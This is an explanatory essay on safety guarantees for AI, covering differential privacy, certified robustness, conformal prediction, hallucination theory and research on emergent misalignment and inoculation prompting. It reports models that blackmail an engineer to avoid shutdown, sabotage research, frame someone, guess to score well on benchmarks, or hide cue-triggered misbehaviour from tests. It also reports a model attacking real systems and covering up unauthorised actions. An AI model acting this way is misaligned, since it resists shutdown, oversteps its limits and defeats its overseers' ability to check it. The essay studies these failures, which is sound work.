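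A cue that rarely appears in tests can still cause failures in real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a cue that appears in a share ε of tests and a larger share δ of real use. If the cue raises the failure rate by L, the model fails more often in use than in tests by (δ − ε) × L. Suppose the cue always causes a failure and appears in one test in a million but in 1% of real conversations. Then 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it, and the model fails in about one real conversation in a hundred.

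The rule of three would apply again if the tests were a random sample of real use and the model could not detect which conversations were being checked. A developer can meet both conditions by checking live conversations at random, but only after releasing the model. The result would also hold only while people used the model in the same way and the developer did not fine-tune it, since fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

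## Has theory ever produced a guarantee that engineers rely on?

Three branches of theory give valid guarantees for neural networks of almost any size. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about its training data, certified robustness limits what an attacker can do by altering an input, and conformal prediction limits how often a set of predictions misses the right answer. Government statisticians rely on differential privacy and forecasters use conformal prediction, but certified robustness has mostly stayed in research papers. All three rest on correct proofs, so correctness doesn't explain why certified robustness is used less.

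### Differential privacy

Language models sometimes memorise private details from their training data and repeat them word for word. Differential privacy, which Dwork and others introduced in 2006 for statistics about databases, limits how much any single record can affect the output. Take two datasets, d and d′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

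Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.1, one record can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 2, it can make the outcome up to about 7.4 times as likely. The δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a database includes your medical record. After seeing an output with ε = 2, the attacker can be at most 88% sure that it does (ignoring δ), whatever else they know about you.

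For simple statistics, it is enough to add noise to the answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, so random noise of around 10 hides that person and hardly matters in a count of a million. Neural networks are harder because nobody has a useful limit on how far one example can move the final parameters. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, point out that adding enough noise for the worst case to a finished model would ruin it. They add the noise during training instead:

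1. Pick a random batch, giving every training example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute the gradient for each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to length C if it is longer than that. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
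5. Update the parameters with this noisy average.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

Clipping ensures that no example can move the sum by more than C, and the noise hides movements of that size.

The proofs matter a lot in the last step. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 training steps, each using 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 10^−5. The best earlier theorem gave a total ε of 9.34, which allows one record to make an outcome about 11,000 times more likely. Their new accounting method gave 1.26, which reduces that factor to about 3.5. The training was the same in both cases, so a better proof alone turned a nearly meaningless guarantee into a useful one.

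Differential privacy also limits overfitting. The definition implies that leaving an example out of training can raise the chance of getting it wrong by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. An example left out of training is just a new example, so with i.i.d. data, on average,

true error ≤ e^ε × training error + δ

If ε is 0.1 and the training error is 5%, the true error is at most about 5.5%, however many parameters the network has. If ε is 2, the limit rises to 37%, which is much less useful. Even with ε = 2, private training can't memorise random labels as the networks in the 2016 experiment did. With ten classes, the true error on random labels is 90%, so the training error has to be at least 12%. Conversely, Abadi and colleagues note that techniques against overfitting may hide details of the training examples, though without a guarantee.

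### What privacy costs a language model

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. It was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens.

To keep the noise small relative to the gradients, Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences. In 100,000 steps, the model processed roughly 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats. By the usual estimate, training took more than 40% as much computation as training Llama 3 8B, which has eight times as many parameters. Google planned the run with scaling laws fitted to private training, and these laws predicted the final loss to within 1%.

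The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which has no differential privacy guarantee, and with the 2019 model GPT-2. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also measures how much of the models' writing about science is factually correct.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
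| Sensible endings to passages (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Factual accuracy on science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

In Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) judged the model about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training data. But the large loss on trivia is expected, since an obscure fact may appear in only a few documents. According to Sinha and McKenna, the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in a single training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many.

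Google also tested for memorisation directly. It gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training excerpts and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never reproduced them, even approximately, while every non-private Gemma model sometimes did.

The guarantee is weaker for repeated text. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and *VaultGemma* counts each copy separately. The standard rule for groups of records multiplies ε by the number of copies, so seven copies give an ε of 14 and a factor of 1.2 million (e^14). Interpreting ε therefore requires knowing whether the guarantee protects a sequence, a document or a person. *We Need a Standard* (2025) finds that public registries of deployments don't always label this clearly.

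### Who relies on differential privacy?

The main deployments of differential privacy involve statistics rather than language models. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) cites work on its use by the US Census Bureau, Apple and Wikipedia. The Census Bureau is the clearest example of an organization that relies on the guarantee. US law forbids it to publish data that identify individuals, and it used differential privacy to choose the noise it added to the detailed results of the 2020 census.

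*Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's tools for private fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing language model further on its own sensitive records. This takes much less computation than training from scratch, but it protects only the company's records. The model may already have memorised private details from its original training data.

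Engineers probably wouldn't have adopted differentially private training without the theorem. They already clipped gradients to keep training stable, but they had no reason to add so much noise, because it makes a model worse on nearly every test they normally run. Without the theorem, they also couldn't have known how much noise was enough. Differential privacy mainly benefits the people whose data is in the training set, so it is very different from μP or Adam, which engineers would have wanted even without a proof.

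### Certified robustness

An attacker can often make a network misclassify a photograph by changing it so slightly that nobody would notice. Researchers proposed many defences that seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack. Certified robustness is meant to end this cycle by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction.

The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing. It takes an ordinary classifier, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, and returns the most common answer. Its first proof of robustness used inequalities from differential privacy, which makes sense because both methods use noise to hide a small change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible version of the guarantee. If the classifier gives the winning answer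 on a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half, no change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. On the more familiar scale of 0 to 255, a radius of 0.64 covers an attacker changing one value by 163 or a thousand values by 5 each.

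The proof works by finding the classifier whose accuracy could fall most when an attacker shifts the image. Moving the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. Among classifiers that are right on a share p of the old cloud, the worst case has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. After a shift of length s, it is still right on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ) of the new cloud, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the share of the normal distribution below a given point. With p = 90% and σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.3 reduces the share to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where the majority can change. Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the theorem applies regardless of how the network works.

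In practice, engineers have to estimate p from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to keep the chance of a false certificate below 0.1%, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Their ImageNet classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, got much better results by using a ready-made image generator to remove the noise from each noisy copy before classifying it. At a radius of 0.5, they certified 71% of ImageNet images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, then trained the classifier to be robust to the denoiser's errors. The table shows the share of images for which the prediction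 was both correct and certified.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues (2019) | Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The progress since 2019 is real, but Hedayatnia and colleagues ran certification on only 100 ImageNet images. Their score of 74% therefore has a margin of error of about nine points either way and may not be an improvement on the 71% from 2022.

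Certification is also getting faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. Another approach avoids sampling by building a network whose output can't change faster than its input, so that a confident prediction comes with a certified radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. They certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1, up from 14.2% for an earlier network of this type. That is still far below what smoothing achieves, and the network's accuracy on unperturbed images was only 41%.

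### Why products rarely use it

Even a certificate that took little compute and kept accuracy high would cover only a narrow set of attacks. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left makes no visible difference, but it changes nearly every pixel value. An ImageNet picture usually has about 150,000 values, so if they change by 5 out of 255 on average, the size of the change is at least 7.6, well outside any radius in the table. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) describes the objection that this model of an attacker is too weak in one way, because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, and too strong in another, because they often can't control every pixel that reaches the system.

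Attackers also have easier options. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on systems that detect intruders in network traffic, cites a finding by Apruzzese and others that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical. Someone attacking a chatbot can likewise rewrite the whole request, which a guarantee against small numerical changes does not cover.

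*Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), a position paper that is hopeful about the field's future, concludes that certification has a long way to go before it is widely used to secure AI. Researchers have built new classifiers and training methods around certified robustness, but it is hard to find a company that has released a product or skipped a test because of a certificate.

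### Conformal prediction

Classifiers usually give a probability for each possible label, but these probabilities can be badly wrong. Conformal prediction uses them to produce a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Vovk, Gammerman and their collaborators developed it in the 1990s.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version. An engineer takes a trained classifier and, say, 500 labelled examples that it hasn't seen, then calibrates it:

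1. For each example, compute a score of one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high score means a bad mistake.
2. Sort the scores and find the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With n = 500 this is the 451st smallest.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score would be no higher than that threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

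The proof is short. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the other 500, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking. The set includes the true label if that score is among the 451 smallest, which has a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%.

This argument works for any classifier, but a useless one will produce sets that contain most of the labels. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the method as a way to build on a model that already predicts well, rather than to solve the prediction problem again.

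The 90% is an average over cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that are always right for A and always wrong for B have exactly 90% coverage. An engineer who knows the groups can calibrate each one separately, but no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual case without further assumptions. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage an engineer gets from any one of them varies. With 1,000 calibration examples, it is typically between 88% and 92%.

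The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, sometimes badly. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for predicting chronic kidney disease, with a target coverage of 90%. Four of them met the target on patients from the original dataset. On a small sample of records from a different hospital, coverage fell to between 21% and 25%. One model's prediction sets contained a single label for every patient there, and that label was right for only 24% of them. A doctor could not have detected the failure from the sets alone.

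Conformal prediction needs only a few lines of code and some spare labelled data. The Washington Post used a version of it for live estimates on election night in 2020. Angelopoulos and Bates demonstrate other uses, including outlining tumours, forecasting the weather and flagging toxic comments, but these demonstrations don't show that anyone depends on the guarantee. Two classifiers with the same coverage can also differ in how often they commit to an answer, how often they defer to a person, and how often they are confidently wrong. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that people deciding whether to deploy a classifier care about these rates as well as coverage.

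### What separates the cases

In all three cases, researchers could write the property as an inequality, and the guarantee came from a mechanism that engineers added: clipping and noise during training, a vote over noisy copies of the input, or a threshold fitted to fresh data. None of the proofs depends on understanding what the network has learned. Cohen and colleagues thought it infeasible to reason in any sophisticated way about a large network's decision boundaries, and smoothing avoids the need to. Even the networks in *LipNeXt* get their certificates from a constraint on their design.

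These two conditions seem to make a guarantee possible, but they don't explain whether engineers use it, because randomised smoothing meets both and is not widely used. Its guarantee covers only a small part of what people mean by security. Differential privacy comes much closer to the harm people worry about, which is that publishing something will expose one person's record. Conformal prediction gives forecasters roughly what they want, as long as they only need a guarantee that holds on average.

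Much of the remaining difference in adoption depends on how much accuracy engineers lose and how much data or computation they need. Differential privacy makes a census's large counts only a little less accurate, though it can distort small ones, and the law requires some form of protection anyway. VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier, and most developers of language models have chosen not to accept that loss. Conformal prediction needs a few hundred labelled examples. Smoothing multiplies the computation needed for every prediction and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

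A guarantee's reliability also depends on whether engineers can make its assumptions true. In differential privacy, the engineer adds the random noise, so the guarantee holds for any data and any attacker, provided that the software works properly. A finished model keeps this guarantee even if its users change. Conformal prediction needs new cases to resemble the calibration data, which engineers can't ensure. That is why the kidney models' guarantee failed at another hospital.

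Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the held-out test fits the same pattern. It concerns an error rate that engineers can define, it treats the network as a black box, and it takes little compute.

### Which properties of advanced AI qualify?

Some of the properties that people want from advanced AI do meet these conditions, at least in part:

| Property | Can researchers write it down? | Possible mechanism |
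| --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't reveal a text that appears once in its training data | Yes, with ε and δ | Private training |
| Resists a single malicious training document | Yes, with ε and δ | Private training |
| Is usually right when it chooses to answer | Yes, where people can check the answers | A confidence threshold fitted to fresh examples |
| Can't send files outside a company's network | Yes | Access controls outside the model |
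| Is honest | Only in narrow cases | None known |
| Doesn't cause serious harm | Only for specific harms | None known in general |

Differentially private training helps against malicious data because it limits the influence of every record, including any an attacker wrote. But the protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows, and an attacker who can plant one document on the web can probably plant ten. With ε = 2, one poisoned sequence can make a behaviour at most 7.4 times likelier, but the limit for ten sequences is about 485 million times.

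Honesty is harder to define than accuracy. A model can be honest and mistaken, or say something true in order to mislead. To know whether a model has lied, researchers have to know what it believes. That probably means understanding the network's internals, which none of the three guarantees requires.

Whether an answer causes serious harm depends on what happens after the model gives it. The same explanation of a chemical reaction may help a student or a poisoner. Robustness researchers haven't even agreed on a formula for when two pictures look the same to a person, and *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* lists the belief that there is no such formula as one of the field's basic assumptions. A developer could train a classifier to recognise harmful answers and certify that the model rarely triggers it. The certificate would then cover only the answers that the classifier recognises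 as harmful, and an attacker would look for harmful answers that it misses.

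## Has research on generalisation changed how AI models are made safe?

No known method guarantees that a model will be honest or harmless, so developers train models on examples of good behaviour and then test them. The examples can cover only a tiny share of the situations a model will encounter, so the training is useful only if the model generalises from them. Some recent findings about how models generalise have changed what developers do, though most came from experiments rather than theorems.

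### Why language models make things up

Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his co-authors asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations, and they can be costly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that included invented court cases.

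Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, traced the problem to ordinary classification errors. Any language model can double as a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Suppose we test this classifier on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training distribution and half random falsehoods. Then

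error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements the classifier accepts with how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

An example shows where the 2 comes from. If the classifier accepts 10% of the falsehoods and rejects 30% of the true statements, its error rate on the mixture is 20%.

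1. The model gives each accepted falsehood a probability above 1/|E|. Together these are 10% of all the falsehoods, so the model produces them at least 10% of the time.
2. A well-calibrated model gives about 30% of its probability to everything the classifier rejects. True statements can account for very little of this, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% therefore goes to falsehoods.

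The model's error rate is then at least about 40%, twice the classifier's.

Birthdays are hard to predict because they follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. A model with no information about them can only guess at random. The classifier built from it is wrong half the time, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, which is how often a random date is wrong. Kalai and Vempala's 2023 theorem, which the newer one generalises, covers models that have seen some of the facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This again uses the Good–Turing estimate, applied to facts instead of kinds of failure.

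Most bounds in learning theory give a maximum error rate, but this one gives a minimum. It shows that training on perfectly accurate text wouldn't prevent hallucinations. The result applies to a well-calibrated model that has only learned to imitate text, so it doesn't show that hallucinations are inevitable. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its miscalibration, δ, is so large that the theorem doesn't constrain its error rate. Further training could therefore teach a model to decline to answer.

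Kalai and colleagues think language models often guess instead of admitting ignorance because of how benchmarks award points. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune their models for high scores are teaching them to guess. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the main existing benchmarks score answers, because adding a few more hallucination tests would leave most of the incentive in place.

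The advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Some exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and engineers had found ways to reduce hallucinations with human feedback before theory explained why hallucinations start.

### Did the scoring change?

The way models are tested has changed in some places. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, scored from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, and declining loses none, so a guess is worthwhile only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In October 2026 the test made up 15% of the firm's main index of model ability, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not guessing (Artificial Analysis, 2026). None of the other eight tests in the index had a separate weight for not guessing. According to the firm, another of its indexes includes questions from the benchmark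 Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. That is close to what Kalai and colleagues had in mind, though it is unclear whether their paper prompted it.

Models differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining, which Artificial Analysis measures as a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. In the firm's earlier results, the very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

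Such a wide range suggests that guessing now depends more on developers' choices than on any mathematical minimum. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, and fourteen months later the company's best model had the highest of these rates. Its rate might have been even higher without their work. But OpenAI stood to gain from reducing it. If the index simply adds up its weighted parts, cutting Astra's rate from 59% to 4% would add almost three points to its score, more than half of its five-point lead over its predecessor. Astra would lose a little of that gain through lower accuracy, since some guesses are right.

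### Narrow training with broad effects

Unlike hallucination, which was a familiar problem before anyone proved a theorem about it, emergent misalignment was a surprise. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that favoured AI rule over humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

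As a control, the researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the prompts, so that the user requested insecure code for a computer security class. This model showed almost no broad misalignment. The code alone therefore couldn't explain the effect, and what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions seems to matter.

An ordinary generalisation bound would not have revealed the problem, because the model behaved as it had been trained to on new coding requests. The problem appeared on questions that nobody had thought were related.

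Researchers have since looked for ways to predict or avoid the damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for a version of the model that had learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example. They had more success with prediction, finding that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Developers could eventually use this to identify which questions to worry about before training starts, but so far the pattern is empirical and has no proof.

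### Asking for bad behaviour during training

The control experiment with the security class suggests a remedy. If a developer can't remove every bad example from the training data, she can add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to the instruction, so training is less likely to change how it acts in general. This is called inoculation prompting, and two papers with that title appeared in October 2025.

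One of them, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested with no instruction, or with one to be helpful, honest and harmless, the models no longer showed emergent misalignment. But telling them "You are evil" easily brought it back, "You write insecure code" brought some of it back, and even "You write secure code" had some effect. Inoculation therefore makes bad behaviour depend on a cue, so ordinary tests may miss it.

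The other paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), offers a simple theory of how much an instruction helps. Suppose the training rewards push a model's answers to a brevity of 8 on a ten-point scale. A model that starts at 2 has to move up by 6. If an instruction to be brief takes it to 7, training moves it by only 1, and a fixed fraction of that change carries over to ordinary requests. An instruction that takes it to 9 is too strong, because training then makes the model less brief.

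The experimenters tested this idea on 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for evaluation, with rewards for answers that were both playful and brief. When the training requests asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training but picked up almost none of the brevity. Instructions that were too strong backfired in some cases, as the theory predicts. An engineer could use this to choose an instruction by trying several on the untrained model, which takes much less computation than training with each one. But the theory came after the method, and it assumes that the fraction that carries over is roughly constant.

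At least one developer has adopted inoculation prompting. Anthropic said in November 2025, when it published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, that it had started using the method to train Claude. Outsiders can't easily tell how much difference it makes to a released model.

### Training on reasons

Anthropic has published more about another change to its training. In 2025 its researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the tests, models could use tools such as email, but nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat.

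Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the transcripts in which the model behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. They got much better results when they instructed the model to discuss its ethics and values while writing the transcripts, then removed the instruction before training. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

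| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the examples in the last row, a user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so it never has to act. This data was much less like the tests, yet it matched the best result with a twenty-eighth as much text. Domain adaptation theory gives no reason to expect this, since its bound gets worse as the training and test data become easier to tell apart. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each one to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate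 was 19%.

Training on the advice also improved behaviour in more distant situations, and the resulting model did better in a broad automated audit than models trained on either set of similar dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider that risky, because the developer loses a way of detecting a problem that mostly remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

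Kutasov and colleagues suspect that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 did behave worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. So they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, none of which involved blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

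OpenAI's researchers had less success with a similar idea. Their paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, describes training a model on documents about misaligned AIs. This made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, which may explain the different results. The contrast is still a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's method works everywhere.

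Anthropic changed its practice because of this research and has used these methods in its safety training since Claude Opus 4.5. It also made more routine improvements, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the progress in its released models. The experiments came first and led to the explanation about science fiction, without any theorem.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, was less optimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned cases of Claude attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take. His view is compatible with the May results, which showed that some kinds of training generalise much better than others. But it suggests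 that developers still often find out how well training generalises only after they have done it.

### Search without theory

If nobody can predict which training data will generalise, one option is to try many different datasets. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do this for ten known failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, aiming to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer automated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

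The agents' best method was better than any produced by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help. A theory of generalisation is less valuable when an agent can run an experiment in half an hour, but this applies only to failures that a benchmark can measure. Agents can't search this way for fixes for failures that nobody has noticed or that appear only in much more capable models.

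### Do any of these fixes come with a bound?

Of the changes described here, only the work on hallucination comes with a theorem about error rates, and that theorem gives only a lower bound. Developers can use it to show that a base model will make things up, but not that a finished model rarely does. The small body of theory on inoculation predicts average effects and sets no limit on how badly a model might behave. For emergent misalignment, researchers have no useful theorem that limits how far training on one task can change a model's behaviour on others.

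A developer can still use a held-out test to estimate an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves in situations like those tested. If the model behaves well in 1,000 fresh dilemmas from the same generator, then by the rule of three its rate of misbehaviour in such dilemmas is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might well have passed such a test, because its training used dilemmas of the same kind, but it still misbehaved in other situations.

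## Could a theory of deep learning yield safety guarantees?

Ideally, a developer would know before training a model how it will behave in situations that her tests don't cover. Researchers in two programmes, learning mechanics and singular learning theory, are trying to make this possible by explaining how networks learn. Other theorists try to prove limits on harm that hold whatever goes on inside the network. This work has produced a lot of correct mathematics, but so far no safety guarantee for a large model.

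### What learning mechanics can predict

Simon and colleagues want a theory that starts from the equations of training and makes numerical predictions that anyone can check. They are optimistic partly because researchers can record every parameter and gradient of a neural network during training, and few other sciences allow measurement this complete.

One of the best results so far concerns how sharply the loss curves during training. Suppose gradient descent is in a valley with curvature h, at position x measured from the bottom. The gradient is hx, so one step with learning rate η moves it to (1 − ηh)x. If η is 0.02 and h is 90, the step overshoots to −0.8x, which is closer to the bottom. If h is 110, it overshoots to −1.2x, and each step lands further away than the last. The steps grow when h is above 2/η, which is 100 here.

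In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the steepest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays there, whereas one might expect training to stay well below this boundary or to fail on crossing it. Theorists have since explained that the curvature stops rising because the overshooting pushes the parameters towards flatter regions.

Theorists can also predict the order in which some simple networks learn things. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a model that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved exactly. If a is the amount of a pattern that the network has learned and s is the pattern's full strength, then

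τ × (rate of change of a) = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the timescale. Starting from a = 0.001, the network is halfway to learning a pattern of strength 4 after about 1.0τ, but it takes about 3.5τ to get halfway with a pattern of strength 1. A similar formula for large models might warn a developer when to expect a rare behaviour to appear. This one covers only networks whose output is a linear function of their input.

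Simon and colleagues make fairly modest claims about safety. They think regulators will struggle to govern a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could identify the variables worth describing. They also hope to support mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and acknowledge that their own work is the furthest from psychology.

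*Quick Paper Review* objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding, let alone auditing, the algorithm that a particular network has learned. This seems right, and it matters more than the programme's preference for averages over worst cases, because an average can support a guarantee. Suppose someone proved that models from a training recipe cause harm in one use in a million, averaged over all possible training runs. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of runs could then produce a model that causes harm more often than once in 10,000 uses. But nobody has a formula for the average rate of deception, as theorists do for average loss and curvature.

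A commenter on the review draws a comparison from physics. The way a gas behaves hardly depends on the details of its molecules, but whether a piece of metal cracks can depend on the flaws in that particular piece. Learning mechanics has done well with general properties like the behaviour of a gas, whereas a rare dangerous behaviour may depend on the details of a particular model.

### How singular learning theory measures simplicity

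The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, an attempt to work out which of many possible solutions a learner will reach. The research group Timaeus has led the effort to apply it to AI safety.

The theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025), a talk by one of the group's researchers, gives the example of a unit that always outputs zero. The weights that carry its output to the next layer can take any value without changing what the network does. A solution with more of this freedom takes up more of the space of possible parameters.

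A tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right output is always zero. With suitable scaling, its loss is a²b². If both parameters range from −1 to 1, about 5.6% of settings have a loss of at most 0.0001, because b can be almost anything when a is close to zero. If the loss were a² + b², which has a single best setting, only 0.008% of settings would have a loss that low.

As we lower the permitted loss, ε, the share of parameter settings that meet it shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. For the loss a² + b², λ is 1, and for a²b² it is ½, though in the second case the share also has a logarithmic factor. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much smaller.

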